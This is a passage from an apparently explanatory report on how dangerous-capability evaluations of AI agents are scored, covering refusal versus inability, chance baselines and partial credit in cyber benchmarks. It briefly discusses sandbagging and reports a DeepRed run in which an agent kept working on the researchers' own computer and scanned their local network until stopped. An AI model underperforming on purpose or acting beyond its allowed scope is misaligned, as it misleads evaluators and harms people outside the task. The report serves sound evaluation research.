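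The most direct way to separate refusal from inability is to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar when it switched off the cyber classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should publish results both with and without safeguards. In their example, which uses older models, o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70–75% on multiple-choice chemistry questions, which rarely trigger refusals. On 39 dangerous open-ended versions, GPT-4o complied half the time and o1 only 10–15% of the time. Scoring only the open-ended answers would have made o1 look far less knowledgeable. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that a version without safeguards may not exist, because developers often train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the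 same time, in which case they would have to build one for the test.

Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is harder to detect. A model that fails on purpose could garble its commands or write valid ones that lead nowhere, so its validity rate could be high or low. Evaluators can at least test their elicitation methods on a model trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contains a password. If the methods do not bring out the skill without the password, they might also miss a skill that a model is hiding on its own.

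### Harmless because incapable: phone agents

*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that distinguishes avoiding harm by choice from avoiding it through incapacity. People carried out tasks on real Android phones, and the researchers picked 700 moments when the next tap could cause harm. In one, a user has asked for a song, and the screen shows that it requires a paid subscription. The safe action is to ask the user before paying, and the unsafe one is to tap "subscribe".

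At each moment, the agent receives the instruction, the recent history and the current screen, and proposes one action. A program compares this action with a safe and an unsafe reference action. For taps, it measures the distance to each target on the screen. An action that matches neither goes into a third category, which Tang and colleagues describe as failing to do anything useful. The table gives results for four of the eight agents on the 684 moments the program could score, and their scores on ordinary phone tasks.

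| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 53.0% |
| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 47.9% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 26.7% |

AutoGLM avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini, but it chose the safe action only 19.0% of the time. Across the eight agents, the score on ordinary tasks correlated at 0.91 with how often an agent took either the safe or the unsafe action, but at only 0.24 with the share of those actions that were safe. Eight agents are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but the gap between them is large.

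Tang and colleagues also tested five models on a subset of about 200 moments with the screenshots removed. The average share of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%, while the share of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, so the models would look safer without screenshots on a test that counts only unsafe actions.

The third category includes valid actions, such as tapping an irrelevant part of the screen, so a validity rate would miss much of the incapacity that this test detects. It also includes some sensible behaviour. In 98 of its 2,390 cases, the agent asked the user for confirmation when the safe reference was a different action, such as a tap. Counting all 98 as safe would raise each agent's safe rate by at most 4.8 points. The wording of the instructions matters more. When the researchers gave Gemini a prompt that required fewer confirmations, its share of useless actions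 rose from 30.0% to 46.5%.

### Low validity as a warning about the test

The validity rate matters most when evaluators want to rule a capability out. If none of an agent's 100 runs succeeds and 60 are invalid, the evaluators have seen only 40 proper attempts. The other 60 may have failed for a shallow reason that better elicitation would remove, and someone misusing the model could remove it too. In 2024, for example, METR could not confidently set an upper limit on the capabilities of OpenAI's o1 models, partly because many failures still looked fixable after it had improved the harness.

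Some invalid actions do reveal a lack of understanding. The undefended Llama model in *Heads of Security* produced 203 invalid outputs. In 152 of them it repeated itself without giving a next step, and in another 42 it repeated itself and made up a tool's reply. A more lenient parser would not help with most of these, because they contain no intended action to recover. An agent that calls a password-cracking tool without naming a target may have mistyped the command, or it may not know which machine to attack.

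To measure how much format errors affect the results, evaluators can repair the format, rerun the task and compare. The repair should change only the form of a command. Adding a missing bracket is fair, but filling in the target machine does part of the task for the agent. In the chess experiments, it was unclear how much of the improvement came from the helper models' own moves.

The comparison also needs a control, because a second attempt raises the score even if nothing has changed. If the evaluators rerun Agent A's 60 invalid runs in the original harness, they should expect about six more successes, which would lift its success rate from 10% to 16%. It is fairer to make 100 new runs in each harness. If Agent A succeeds about 10 times in the original and 25 times in the repaired one, formatting errors were preventing it from completing tasks it had the skill to do. If it succeeds about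 10 times in both, malformed commands were not the main obstacle, and the transcripts of the repaired runs should show where the agent now gets stuck.

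## Finding the score that chance alone would give

To interpret a score, evaluators compare it with a chance baseline, the score of a policy that lacks the skill they are testing. A score of 25% is no better than guessing on a test with four options per question, but it may be better than an expert's score on a test where guessing almost never works. Validity rates, success rates and progress scores need separate baselines, because a policy can take only valid actions and still score zero on success and progress.

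| Policy | What it does | Scores it helps to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | Writes characters without regard to the format | Validity rate |
| Guessing | Picks one of the possible answers at random | Multiple-choice scores, milestones with few possible answers |
| Constant answer | Gives the same answer or command every time | Any score, if one answer is common |
| Doing nothing | Ends the run at once | Success rate and progress score |
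| Random valid actions | Picks at random among the actions the environment allows | Success rate, conditional success rate and progress score |

Random text almost never forms a working tool call, so the chance baseline for a validity rate is usually close to zero. A lenient parser can raise that baseline a lot. For example, a parser that takes the first letter from A to D in a reply as the answer will find one in almost any paragraph.

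Running random valid actions shows what an agent can achieve by knowing the rules without the skill. Agent C in the earlier example wrote only valid commands and copied the file in 10 of 100 runs. If random valid commands also copy the file in about 10% of runs, Agent C has shown no hacking skill. If they never copy it in thousands of runs, Agent C's ten successes are good evidence of skill.

Giving the same answer every time can score surprisingly well, but evaluators have to choose that answer carefully. Wang and colleagues found that always answering "unsafe" scores 0.690 out of 1 on one safety benchmark, above five of 21 real models. For numerical questions, *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) uses the average of all the correct answers on a topic. If those answers are 6, 12 and 15, the baseline always answers 11 and is never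 right, because the scorer normally accepts only answers within 1%. The most common correct answer would usually be a harder baseline to beat.

### Correcting a multiple-choice score

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, with a probability c of guessing right. Its expected score is k + (1 − k)c. Solving for k gives the usual correction for chance:

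corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance).

With four options, random guessing would score 25% on average, so a score of 40% corrected for chance is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20%. On a test of 100 questions, the model would know 20 answers and guess 20 of the other 80 correctly.

The correction assumes that the model either identifies the right answer or picks at random from all the options. A model that can always rule out two of the four options, but can't distinguish between the other two, will score 50%. The correction turns this into 33%, although the model can't identify the right answer to any question.

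The correction for chance also assumes that the model answers every question. Suppose half of a model's replies to four-option questions are unreadable, and 40% of the readable ones are right. The model scores 20% over all questions, which the correction turns into −7%. But a guesser with half its replies unreadable would score only 12.5%, so the model did better than chance. Correcting the score on the readable replies alone gives 20%, but this estimate is too high if the unreadable replies were mainly to hard questions.

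### Chance levels of biology and chemistry tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark tests hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions. According to *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), it has 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, each with four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. Individual scores vary by luck, and on the chemistry questions a guesser would score between about 21% and 29% in 95% of tests.

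A policy can score much higher than 25% without using any knowledge of biology. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP's biology questions. Always choosing it would give a corrected score of 23%, the same as knowing almost a quarter of the answers and guessing the rest. The same paper tested Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with the options in every possible order. The model answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders, and it still did so for 39 of them when given only the options.

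To reduce this problem, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) dropped the biology questions that models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, distinguishes between two ways of answering without seeing the question: spotting the odd option out and working out what the question must have been. The second can take real knowledge, so an options-only score may overstate how much of a model's result comes from shortcuts.

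The score from chance alone is far lower when several answers may be correct. In the Virology Capabilities Test, each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it marks every one correctly. Guessing at random on n statements succeeds with probability (1/2)^n, which is 6.25% for four statements and about 0.1% for ten. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a score of 21.1% for human experts on the questions without images. A score of 25% would therefore beat the experts on those questions, even though random guessing would give the same score on WMDP.

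The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses Meta's own biology test, in which 200 questions have one correct answer and 100 have several. Averaging the two parts would mix scores with very different chance levels, so each part needs its own baseline. Comparing the model with experts helps, because the experts face the same format. On a separate molecular biology test whose questions have several correct answers, the median expert scored 33.0%.

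Even for a fixed format, chance depends on how the guesser guesses. *CyberSOCEval* (2025), a benchmark for defensive cybersecurity, includes malware questions with nine options, of which any number may be correct. It puts the chance level between 0.63% and 4.3%. The lower figure is for a guesser that first picks how many options to select, from one to nine, and then picks that many at random. If K options are correct, its chance of an exact match is

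(1/9) × 1 / C(9, K),

where C(9, K) is the number of ways to choose K options out of nine. Averaged over the questions in the test, this comes to 0.63%. The higher figure is for a guesser that always selects one option. About 39% of the questions have exactly one correct option, and it finds that option one time in nine (0.388 / 9 = 4.3%). The higher figure is the safer baseline, since a model could learn to select one option without learning anything about malware.

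### Random actions over many steps

An agent task has no fixed list of answers, but evaluators can calculate a chance level in a simple case. Suppose a task takes k steps, there are m valid actions at each step, exactly one of them is right, and a single mistake ends the run. An agent that picks at random among the valid actions completes the task with probability

(1/m) × (1/m) × … × (1/m) = (1/m)^k.

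An agent that chooses at random from ten valid actions at each step completes a one-step task 10% of the time, a three-step task 0.1% of the time and a five-step task once in 100,000 runs.

Random text does far worse. If one random string in 1,000 is a valid action, the chance of the right action falls to one in 10,000 per step, and the chance of completing five steps falls to one in 10^20. A model that learned to write only valid actions would be 10^15 times more likely to succeed. Its validity rate would rise from 0.1% to 100%, but an evaluator with 100 runs would almost certainly see no successes before or after the change.

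The formula is very sensitive to its assumptions. Suppose the task still has five steps and ten valid actions at each step, but a wrong action does no harm and the agent may take 100 actions in total. The agent now needs only five right choices in 100 tries, each with a 10% chance of being right, so its chance of success rises from one in 100,000 to about 98%. Real tasks are usually somewhere in between. Some mistakes lock an account or set off an alarm, and others waste only a little time. Evaluators therefore have to run the random policy in the actual environment, with the same limits as the model.

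The multiple-choice correction doesn't work for such tasks. Suppose a task has four steps with ten valid actions at each, and an agent knows the first three steps but guesses the last. The agent succeeds in 10% of runs. A fully random policy would succeed in one of every 10,000 runs, so the corrected score is still almost 10%. On a multiple-choice test, that score would mean that the agent knows 10% of the answers, but this agent knows three of the four steps and still can't reliably complete the task.

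Guessing is also a much bigger problem for some parts of a task than for others. A hidden flag made of 16 random hexadecimal characters has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so an agent that submitted a million guesses would have about one chance in 18 trillion of finding it. But if the agent must identify which of 12 machines hosts the database to reach a milestone, a random guess is right one time in 12, or 8.3%. Three different guesses raise this to 25%, and an agent with unlimited guesses will always reach the milestone. If the milestone carries a quarter of the credit, a single guess adds about two points to the average progress score.

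The correction works for this milestone on its own if the agent gets one guess. If the agent names the right machine in 30% of runs, its corrected score is (0.30 − 0.083) / 0.917, or about 24%.

A long flag prevents guessing, but a model might have memorised it. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* rates the answers in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, as too complex to guess, but notes that Cybench has no protection against its tasks ending up in training data. Evaluators can check for memorised flags by giving the model the task description without access to the environment, since any correct flag it then submits must have come from outside the environment.

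### Agents that do nothing or submit nonsense

An agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the airline's rules don't allow to be changed. The grader passes these runs if the database stays as it was. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* reports that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o passed 35% of the airline tasks. An agent that just prints the whole database passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because for some tasks the grader only checks that the expected text appears somewhere in the reply.

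In a dangerous capability evaluation, a model that refused every task would get the same score as the agent that does nothing. Correcting for chance would not solve this. It would give the GPT-4o agent a score of −5%, although that agent may have completed tasks that an idle agent cannot. Separate success rates for the tasks an idle agent passes and for the rest would be more informative.

Under the paper's Agentic Benchmark Checklist, benchmark developers should report the results of trivial agents. Of the ten benchmarks the researchers assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, included such a result, which was the score of a search engine. Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) report in *MultiVerse* that their benchmark of office and consumer tasks meets 28 of the 33 checklist items that apply to it.

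Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, also found that an empty run passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench. They mainly study their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent downloads trade records page by page, removes duplicates and summary rows, and submits the result with a log. The original scorer checked whether the number of submitted rows matched the number the agent had declared, and gave credit for logging retries, but never compared the records with the correct ones.

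Of three submissions prepared to test this scorer, an empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, while a file of 2,345 invented records and the correct file each scored 0.987. Treating 0.648 as the chance level and applying the correction would give both of these files 0.963. No correction can separate them, because the scorer measures something close to validity and reports it as success.

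The harness also hid differences between models, because it retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the file itself. On the published leaderboard, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. Zhang and colleagues then tested seven models on one task with the old and new versions of both the harness and the scorer. With the old harness, all seven models tied under either scorer. With the new harness, which left that work to the models, and the new scorer, which compared their records with the correct ones, scores ranged from 0 to 1.

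Some low scores under the new harness still reflect failures to submit. Llama 3.3 70B scored zero on every task, but it had collected about 83% of the records in a version where the harness handled paging and file writing. In the new harness it fetched records and then submitted an empty file.

### Solving household tasks without looking

A policy that does nothing or acts at random may be too weak a baseline if a simple routine can solve the task. ALFWorld is a set of text games in which an agent does household chores, such as finding a bowl, cleaning it and putting it in a cabinet. At each step, the agent gets a description of what it sees and a list of valid actions. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, wrote a script that searches the likeliest places first, based on where objects were in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the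 object is there, and then follows a fixed routine. The script solved all 134 test games, in 9.7 steps on average.

A second version of the script, which reads the list of valid actions but not the description, also solved every game. This works because the list includes "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" only when the bowl is in that cabinet. Chen and Chen then tested language models with the descriptions emptied, with false "take" actions added to the list, and with both changes. The table shows the share of games that each policy solved. GiGPO is the method used to train the two strongest models on these games.

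| Policy | Normal | No descriptions | Misleading list | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B with GiGPO | 91.8% | 74.6% | 83.6% | 23.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B with GiGPO | 79.1% | 52.2% | 61.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B without GiGPO | 18.7% | 9.7% | 19.4% | 8.2% |
| Script that reads descriptions | 100% | – | 100% | – |
| Script that reads the list | 100% | – | 18.7% | – |

The strongest model still solved about 75% of the games without any description of its surroundings, so its normal score of 91.8% is weak evidence that it uses those descriptions. The scripts contain knowledge of where objects tend to be and how to do each chore, so they are not pure chance baselines. They limit what the benchmark can demonstrate, because they show that solving these games requires only that knowledge and the ability to recognise the object. The low scores with both changes may overstate how much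 the models depend on the two inputs, because such conditions never occurred in their training.

Evaluators often give the agent a list of valid actions to reduce formatting errors, as in the chess harnesses of Kolasani and colleagues. ALFWorld shows that such a list can also give away part of the solution. In a cyber range, if the menu offered "log in as administrator" only after the agent had found the right password, the agent could infer from the menu that the password worked. Evaluators could avoid this by listing the same commands at every step, whether or not they would succeed.

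The scripts also reveal a weakness that the normal success rate does not show. When Chen and Chen made 30% of the actions that handle objects fail without changing anything, the description-reading script's success rate fell from 100% to 33.6%. A version that repeated an action after seeing "Nothing happens" solved every game despite these failures. The strongest language model repeated a failed action in only 13 of 403 cases, but it still solved 87.3% of games because it noticed the problem later.

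### Random legal moves in chess

Chess shows how far a model can fall below a policy that uses only the rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were well-known opening positions, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and a third had pieces on random squares. A chess program then measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. An illegal move counted as the maximum loss of 1,000.

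The baseline picked a legal move at random. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o lost more than this baseline in all three groups. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning also lost more, except in the well-known positions. Illegal moves were a large part of the reason. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning made them in 33.8% of positions overall, and in at least 70% of those with randomly placed pieces.

Pleiss and colleagues then left out the illegal moves and divided each model's average loss by the random player's. A ratio of 1 means play no better than random legal moves, and 0 means perfect play. In the well-known positions, GPT-5's ratio was about a quarter. With randomly placed pieces, none of the three GPT models did better than random, even on their legal moves. GPT-5's illegal moves therefore hid some of its skill in the well-known positions, while in the random ones, fewer illegal moves would have brought its score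 closer to the random player's but not past it.

If the score is defined as 1 − (loss / 1,000), one minus this ratio equals the multiple-choice correction. But the comparison is flawed because the model's average covers only the positions where it moved legally, while the random player's covers all of them. If models tend to move legally in easier positions, the ratio makes them look better than they are. Scoring the random player on the same positions as the model would be fairer.

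With moderate reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell by 72% across the three groups, so these results do not show the best that current models, or even GPT-5, can do.

### Setting the baselines before the test

Evaluators should choose baselines before they see the model's results, because afterwards it is tempting to pick one that makes the score look impressive or harmless. For an agent task, they can proceed as follows:

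1. For each score they plan to publish, write down which policies from the table at the start could achieve it without the skill. Add a simple script if a fixed routine might solve the task.
2. Test the grader with prepared submissions. Zhang and colleagues use a correct one, an empty one, an invented one, one full of duplicates and one whose log contradicts its data. The correct submission should pass, and the empty and invented ones should score close to zero.
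3. Calculate the chance of guessing each flag and milestone, using the number of guesses that the harness allows. If a milestone has only 12 possible answers, limit the guesses or require evidence, such as a file that exists only on the right machine.
4. Run the idle agent on every task. Repair any task that it passes, or report that task separately.
5. Run random valid actions many times, with the same tools, retries and budget as the model will have. A command line allows endless commands, so the evaluators need a fixed menu of common ones and should publish it. A menu that contains the exact attack makes success by chance much more likely.
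6. Remove the information that the task is supposed to require, such as the question or the agent's observations, and run the model again. This step has to wait for the model itself, but the evaluators can fix the procedure in advance.
7. Publish the highest baseline for each score next to the model's result, with the number of runs behind both.

In the cyber-range example, the idle agent should reach no milestones. An agent that issues random valid commands might do better, because a single network scan could be enough to find the server. If it finds the server in every run and gets no further, the baseline for the progress score is 25%. The older model in the earlier comparison always stopped after finding the server, so it would have done no better than the random agent. The newer model's 75% would still be well above the baseline.

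## Giving partial credit in cyber and other agent benchmarks

Even with sound baselines, evaluators have to decide how much credit an unfinished run deserves. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, point out that under pass/fail scoring a model can get 90% of a process right, fail at the last step and score zero. They recommend milestones but also argue that the score should fit the decision. They consider full completion a useful measure of the risk from a model acting alone, but prefer subtask scores for the risk from a model helping a human attacker, because one completed part may be all the attacker needs.

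### Three agents with the same average

Suppose three agents each attempt the four-milestone cyber-range task 100 times, and each milestone earns a quarter of the credit. Agent E logs in to the server in every run but never gets further. Agent F copies the file in half of its runs and reaches no milestones in the rest. Agent G finds the server but gets no further in half of its runs, and in the other half it gains administrator rights but doesn't copy the file. The table shows the share of runs that reach each milestone.

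| Agent | Finds the server | Logs in | Gains administrator rights | Copies the file | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| F | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| G | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Agents E, F and G all have a progress score of 50%, but F has a success rate of 50% and the other two have 0%. Publishing the success rate as well therefore distinguishes F, the only agent that can carry out the whole attack unattended. E and G still have identical scores, although only G ever gains administrator rights.

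The milestone shares distinguish all three. With equal weights, the progress score is simply the average of these shares:

progress score = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄) / 4,

where p₁ is the share of runs that reach the first milestone, and p₄ is the success rate. Readers can therefore work out both scores from the shares, but they can't work out the shares from the scores. The shares also matter for the risk assessment. An attacker who only needs help getting into the server would prefer Agent E, which logs in every time, to Agent F, which manages it half the time.

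### Guided questions in Cybench

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) contains 40 challenges from capture-the-flag competitions, where teams race to find hidden flags. It splits the challenges into questions that lead towards the flag. The agent gets up to five steps and one answer for each question, then moves on even if its answer was wrong.

One challenge has five questions, starting with which file contains the account credentials and ending with the flag. GPT-4o found the flag but answered only four of the five questions correctly, so it scored 80%. The questions also give hints, since the third names the file that the second asks for. The subtask score therefore measures how far an agent gets with repeated guidance on what to look for, and it may get less far alone.

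The table shows three scores for five of the eight models.

| Model | Flags found without questions | Flags found with questions | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 10.0% | 12.5% | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

Each model had one attempt per challenge, so each challenge is worth 2.5 points in the first two columns. With the questions, Llama went from three flags to six, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from seven to six. The agent had 15 steps for a whole challenge without the questions and five steps per question with them, so the questions also gave it a larger budget in challenges with more than three. o1-preview had the best subtask score but found only four flags without the questions, the same number as Claude 3 Opus, whose subtask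 score was ten points lower.

Cybench can no longer separate the best models by success rate or by subtask score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model solved all 35 Cybench challenges in Anthropic's test on every attempt. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, scores rose from single digits to practically 100% in about two years. Subtask scores don't help because a model that always finds the flag has no partial progress left to measure.

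Partial credit is still useful on harder tasks. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. In May 2026, the eight public models routinely triggered these flaws, but only GPT-5.5 ran code of its own choosing on the target, and it did so for a single flaw, using its developer's own harness. Pass/fail scores would have been at or near zero for all eight. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, succeeded on 18 of the 41.

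Partial credit is most informative while models often complete part of a task but rarely all of it, and that period can be short. According to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), Stanford's AI Index warned that evaluations meant to stay hard for years "are saturated in months".

### Milestones from execution logs: DeepRed

*Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) presents DeepRed, a benchmark that awards partial credit without guiding the agent. The agent controls one virtual machine and attacks another over a private network. It can use a terminal and search the web, but a filter removes published solutions and direct references to the flag. After the run, a grader reads the log and decides which milestones the agent reached.

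The researchers chose ten challenges of low to moderate difficulty, each with a single solution path and a public write-up of it. They turned each write-up into a sequence of milestones, such as identifying a service, recovering credentials or gaining administrator access. An agent earns credit for reaching a milestone, whichever tool it used, and every milestone in a challenge counts equally.

Ten models attempted each challenge three times, for 300 runs in total, with at most 60 steps per run. Every five steps, the harness prompted the agent to reflect and plan. A price limit excluded the most expensive models, so the results do not show what the best models available in April 2026 could do.

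| Model | Average steps per run | Milestones reached | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 57.0 | 35% | 29–44% |
| MiniMax-M1 | 59.9 | 22% | 19–25% |
| Devstral 2512 | 53.2 | 21% | 16–27% |
| MiMo-V2 Flash | 59.7 | 20% | 19–22% |
| Palmyra X5 | 42.7 | 20% | 14–25% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.9 | 16% | 13–18% |
| Nova-2 Lite v1 | 55.4 | 13% | 12–16% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 23.1 | 12% | 10–16% |
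| Qwen3-Next 80B | 31.0 | 12% | 10–13% |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 43.6 | 5% | 3–10% |

The average for a challenge ranged from 10.1% to 24.6%. Agents did best where the solution followed a common pattern and worst where they had to discover something unusual. They made most of their progress in the first 20 steps. After that, some gave up, and others repeated failing commands or started over. Using more tokens did not reliably help. MiMo-V2 Flash used 58.1 million tokens per challenge, against 31.9 million for GPT-5.1 Codex Max, but reached far fewer milestones.

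An average of 35% could come from an agent that always gets about a third of the way or from one that finishes a third of its runs. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag in any of the ten challenges, which suggests that these models were more like Agent E than Agent F. A success rate for the 300 main runs would show whether they were.

A progress score also leaves out anything that happens off the expected path. In one DeepRed run, the agent kept operating on the researchers' own computer even after the target machine was shut down, and it scanned their local network until they noticed and stopped it.

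### Easy steps and hard steps

If the first milestones are easy, an agent can earn a respectable score without showing much skill. ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 capabilities in five tiers, from running the flawed code to taking full control. A model that achieves only the two capabilities in the lowest tier for every flaw scores 2/16, or 12.5%, and one that also achieves the three in the next tier scores 5/16, or 31%. Lee and Brumley treat the lowest tier as "a floor on the ladder rather than a result" because the task includes the patch for the flaw, so that tier mostly tests whether the model can read the patch.

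Evaluators can remove such milestones from the score or report the hard ones separately. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (Kang, Gwon and Park, 2026) reports the share of ExploitBench runs that reach either of the top two tiers alongside the average number of capabilities. *ArgGYM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, gives no credit for goals that were satisfied before the model acted.

Equal weights also treat a trivial step and a very difficult one as the same amount of progress. Irregular's SOLVE+ method rates the difficulty of each step before anyone tests a model. The designers of an evaluation score each step on five capabilities, such as reconnaissance and staying hidden, usually from 0 to 10. They refer to written descriptions of each level and judge difficulty for people, not for models. The ratings c₁ to cₙ then combine into a step score:

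step score = ln(e^c₁ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1)).

The final term cancels the contribution of capabilities rated 0, since e⁰ is 1. Because the formula adds exponentials, the hardest capability has the most influence on the score. Ratings of 3.0 and 1.9 give a step score of 3.2, and two ratings of 3.0 give 3.7. The same formula combines the steps of a scenario, and the designers then add at most two points for the difficulty of planning the whole operation. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step espionage scenario, the hardest step scores 3.4 ("easy"), but the whole scenario scores 5.4 ("medium").

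Evaluators could use SOLVE+ difficulty ratings to weight milestones, although SOLVE+ itself doesn't score an agent's runs. Suppose the four milestones in the cyber range have difficulties of 1, 2, 3 and 1. The table shows the progress scores of an agent that stops after logging in and one that stops after gaining administrator rights.

| Weights | Stops after logging in | Stops after gaining administrator rights |
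|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 75% |
| Proportional to difficulty (1, 2, 3, 1) | 43% | 86% |
| Exponential in difficulty (e¹, e², e³, e¹) | 31% | 92% |

With exponential weights, an agent that never copies the file still scores 92%, because copying it is easy once the agent has administrator rights and so gets little weight. But copying the file is the step that harms the victim, so difficulty weights are better for tracking skill than for estimating damage. As with baselines, evaluators should fix the weights before the test, as *γ-Scape* (2026) does for tasks in a simulated world.

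Averaging partial scores across tasks adds another problem, because half the credit in one task may require much more skill than half in another. *ArgGYM* uses partial scores only to compare models within a task and summarises the whole benchmark by complete success.

### Several routes to the same goal

*PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, lists three requirements for partial credit. An agent that makes no relevant progress should score 0, meaningful progress should earn a proportional share, and perfect completion should score 1. GPT-4o's 80% in the Cybench example breaks the last requirement. An agent in the cyber range would also break it by copying the file without administrator rights, because it would skip a milestone and score 75% for a completed attack.

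Counting only successes that follow a fixed route can greatly understate a model's ability. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a given flaw to retrieve a flag. Claude Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but only 157 of them through the intended flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 36, with 15 through the intended flaw. The lower count is the right measure of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but the higher count is more relevant to whether it can break into the system, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

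The simplest remedy is to give full marks for completing the task. In ExploitBench, an agent that runs code of its own choosing gets all 16 points, even if it skipped some capabilities on the way. This fixes the score only for finished runs, so an agent that takes an unexpected route and stops just short of the goal may still get too little credit.

Evaluators can also write milestones for more than one route. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) uses conditional milestones for agents that operate apps. For example, if a task is to reward a video with coins, the agent gets full credit for either giving the coins or confirming that the account has none. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate sequence of milestones for each route, although they saw no alternative routes in the runs they checked by hand.

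Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* was designed to include several attack routes. Irregular studies real incidents and turns them into attack trees, diagrams that branch wherever an attacker has a choice and record what each step requires. It tests models on single tasks, on one branch of a tree, or on a full campaign with several possible routes. The benchmark also records why a model fails, for example because it chose a wrong branch, reached a dead end or assumed a change that the environment did not allow. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data. It has not published how many points each step earns, so outsiders cannot check the weighting.

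Requiring milestones in a fixed order can prevent undeserved credit. *γ-Scape* credits a step only after the agent has earned credit for everything that step depends on, so one lucky observation cannot count as several achievements. But if the designers are wrong about what a step depends on, the rule makes the fixed-route problem worse. The agent that copies the file without administrator rights would score 50% instead of 75%. *γ-Scape* judges complete success separately, so it does not misreport such a run as unfinished.

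Evaluators also have to decide whether an agent can lose credit. ExploitBench and AgentBoard let it keep any credit it has earned. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), progress can fall, such as when an agent overwrites a correct form entry. In a cyber range, this may depend on the milestone, because an agent that has stolen a file still has it later but can lose access to a server by locking itself out.

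### Programs, people and models as graders

The schemes also differ in who decides whether an agent has reached a milestone.

| Scheme | What it scores | Who grades | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Answers to guiding questions | A program with an answer key | Equal within a challenge |
| DeepRed | Milestones from public write-ups | A language model that reads a summary of the log | Equal within a challenge |
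| ExploitBench | 16 capabilities in five tiers | Programs that test the agent's code | Equal, with full marks for running arbitrary code |
| CyScenarioBench | Tasks, branches and whole campaigns | Not published | Not published |
| SOLVE+ | The difficulty of steps, not an agent's runs | The evaluation's designers, with peer review | Hardest step dominates |

ExploitBench's grading programs run the agent's code against untouched copies of the target, with fresh random values each time, so an agent can't pass by claiming success or printing an answer it saw earlier. Such programs are hard to write for milestones like "identified the right service", because the evidence may exist only in the agent's notes. DeepRed therefore relies on reading the log.

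Two of four human raters independently graded each of 60 logs to check that the milestones were clear enough. Their overall agreement was 0.82, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Even with practice, grading a log took a person up to an hour. One language model then summarised each log and another graded the summary. The best pair of models reached an agreement of 0.72 with the human raters. A poor summary can leave out evidence that the grader needs. When Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries, agreement with the human raters was below zero, or worse than chance, for all four grading models.

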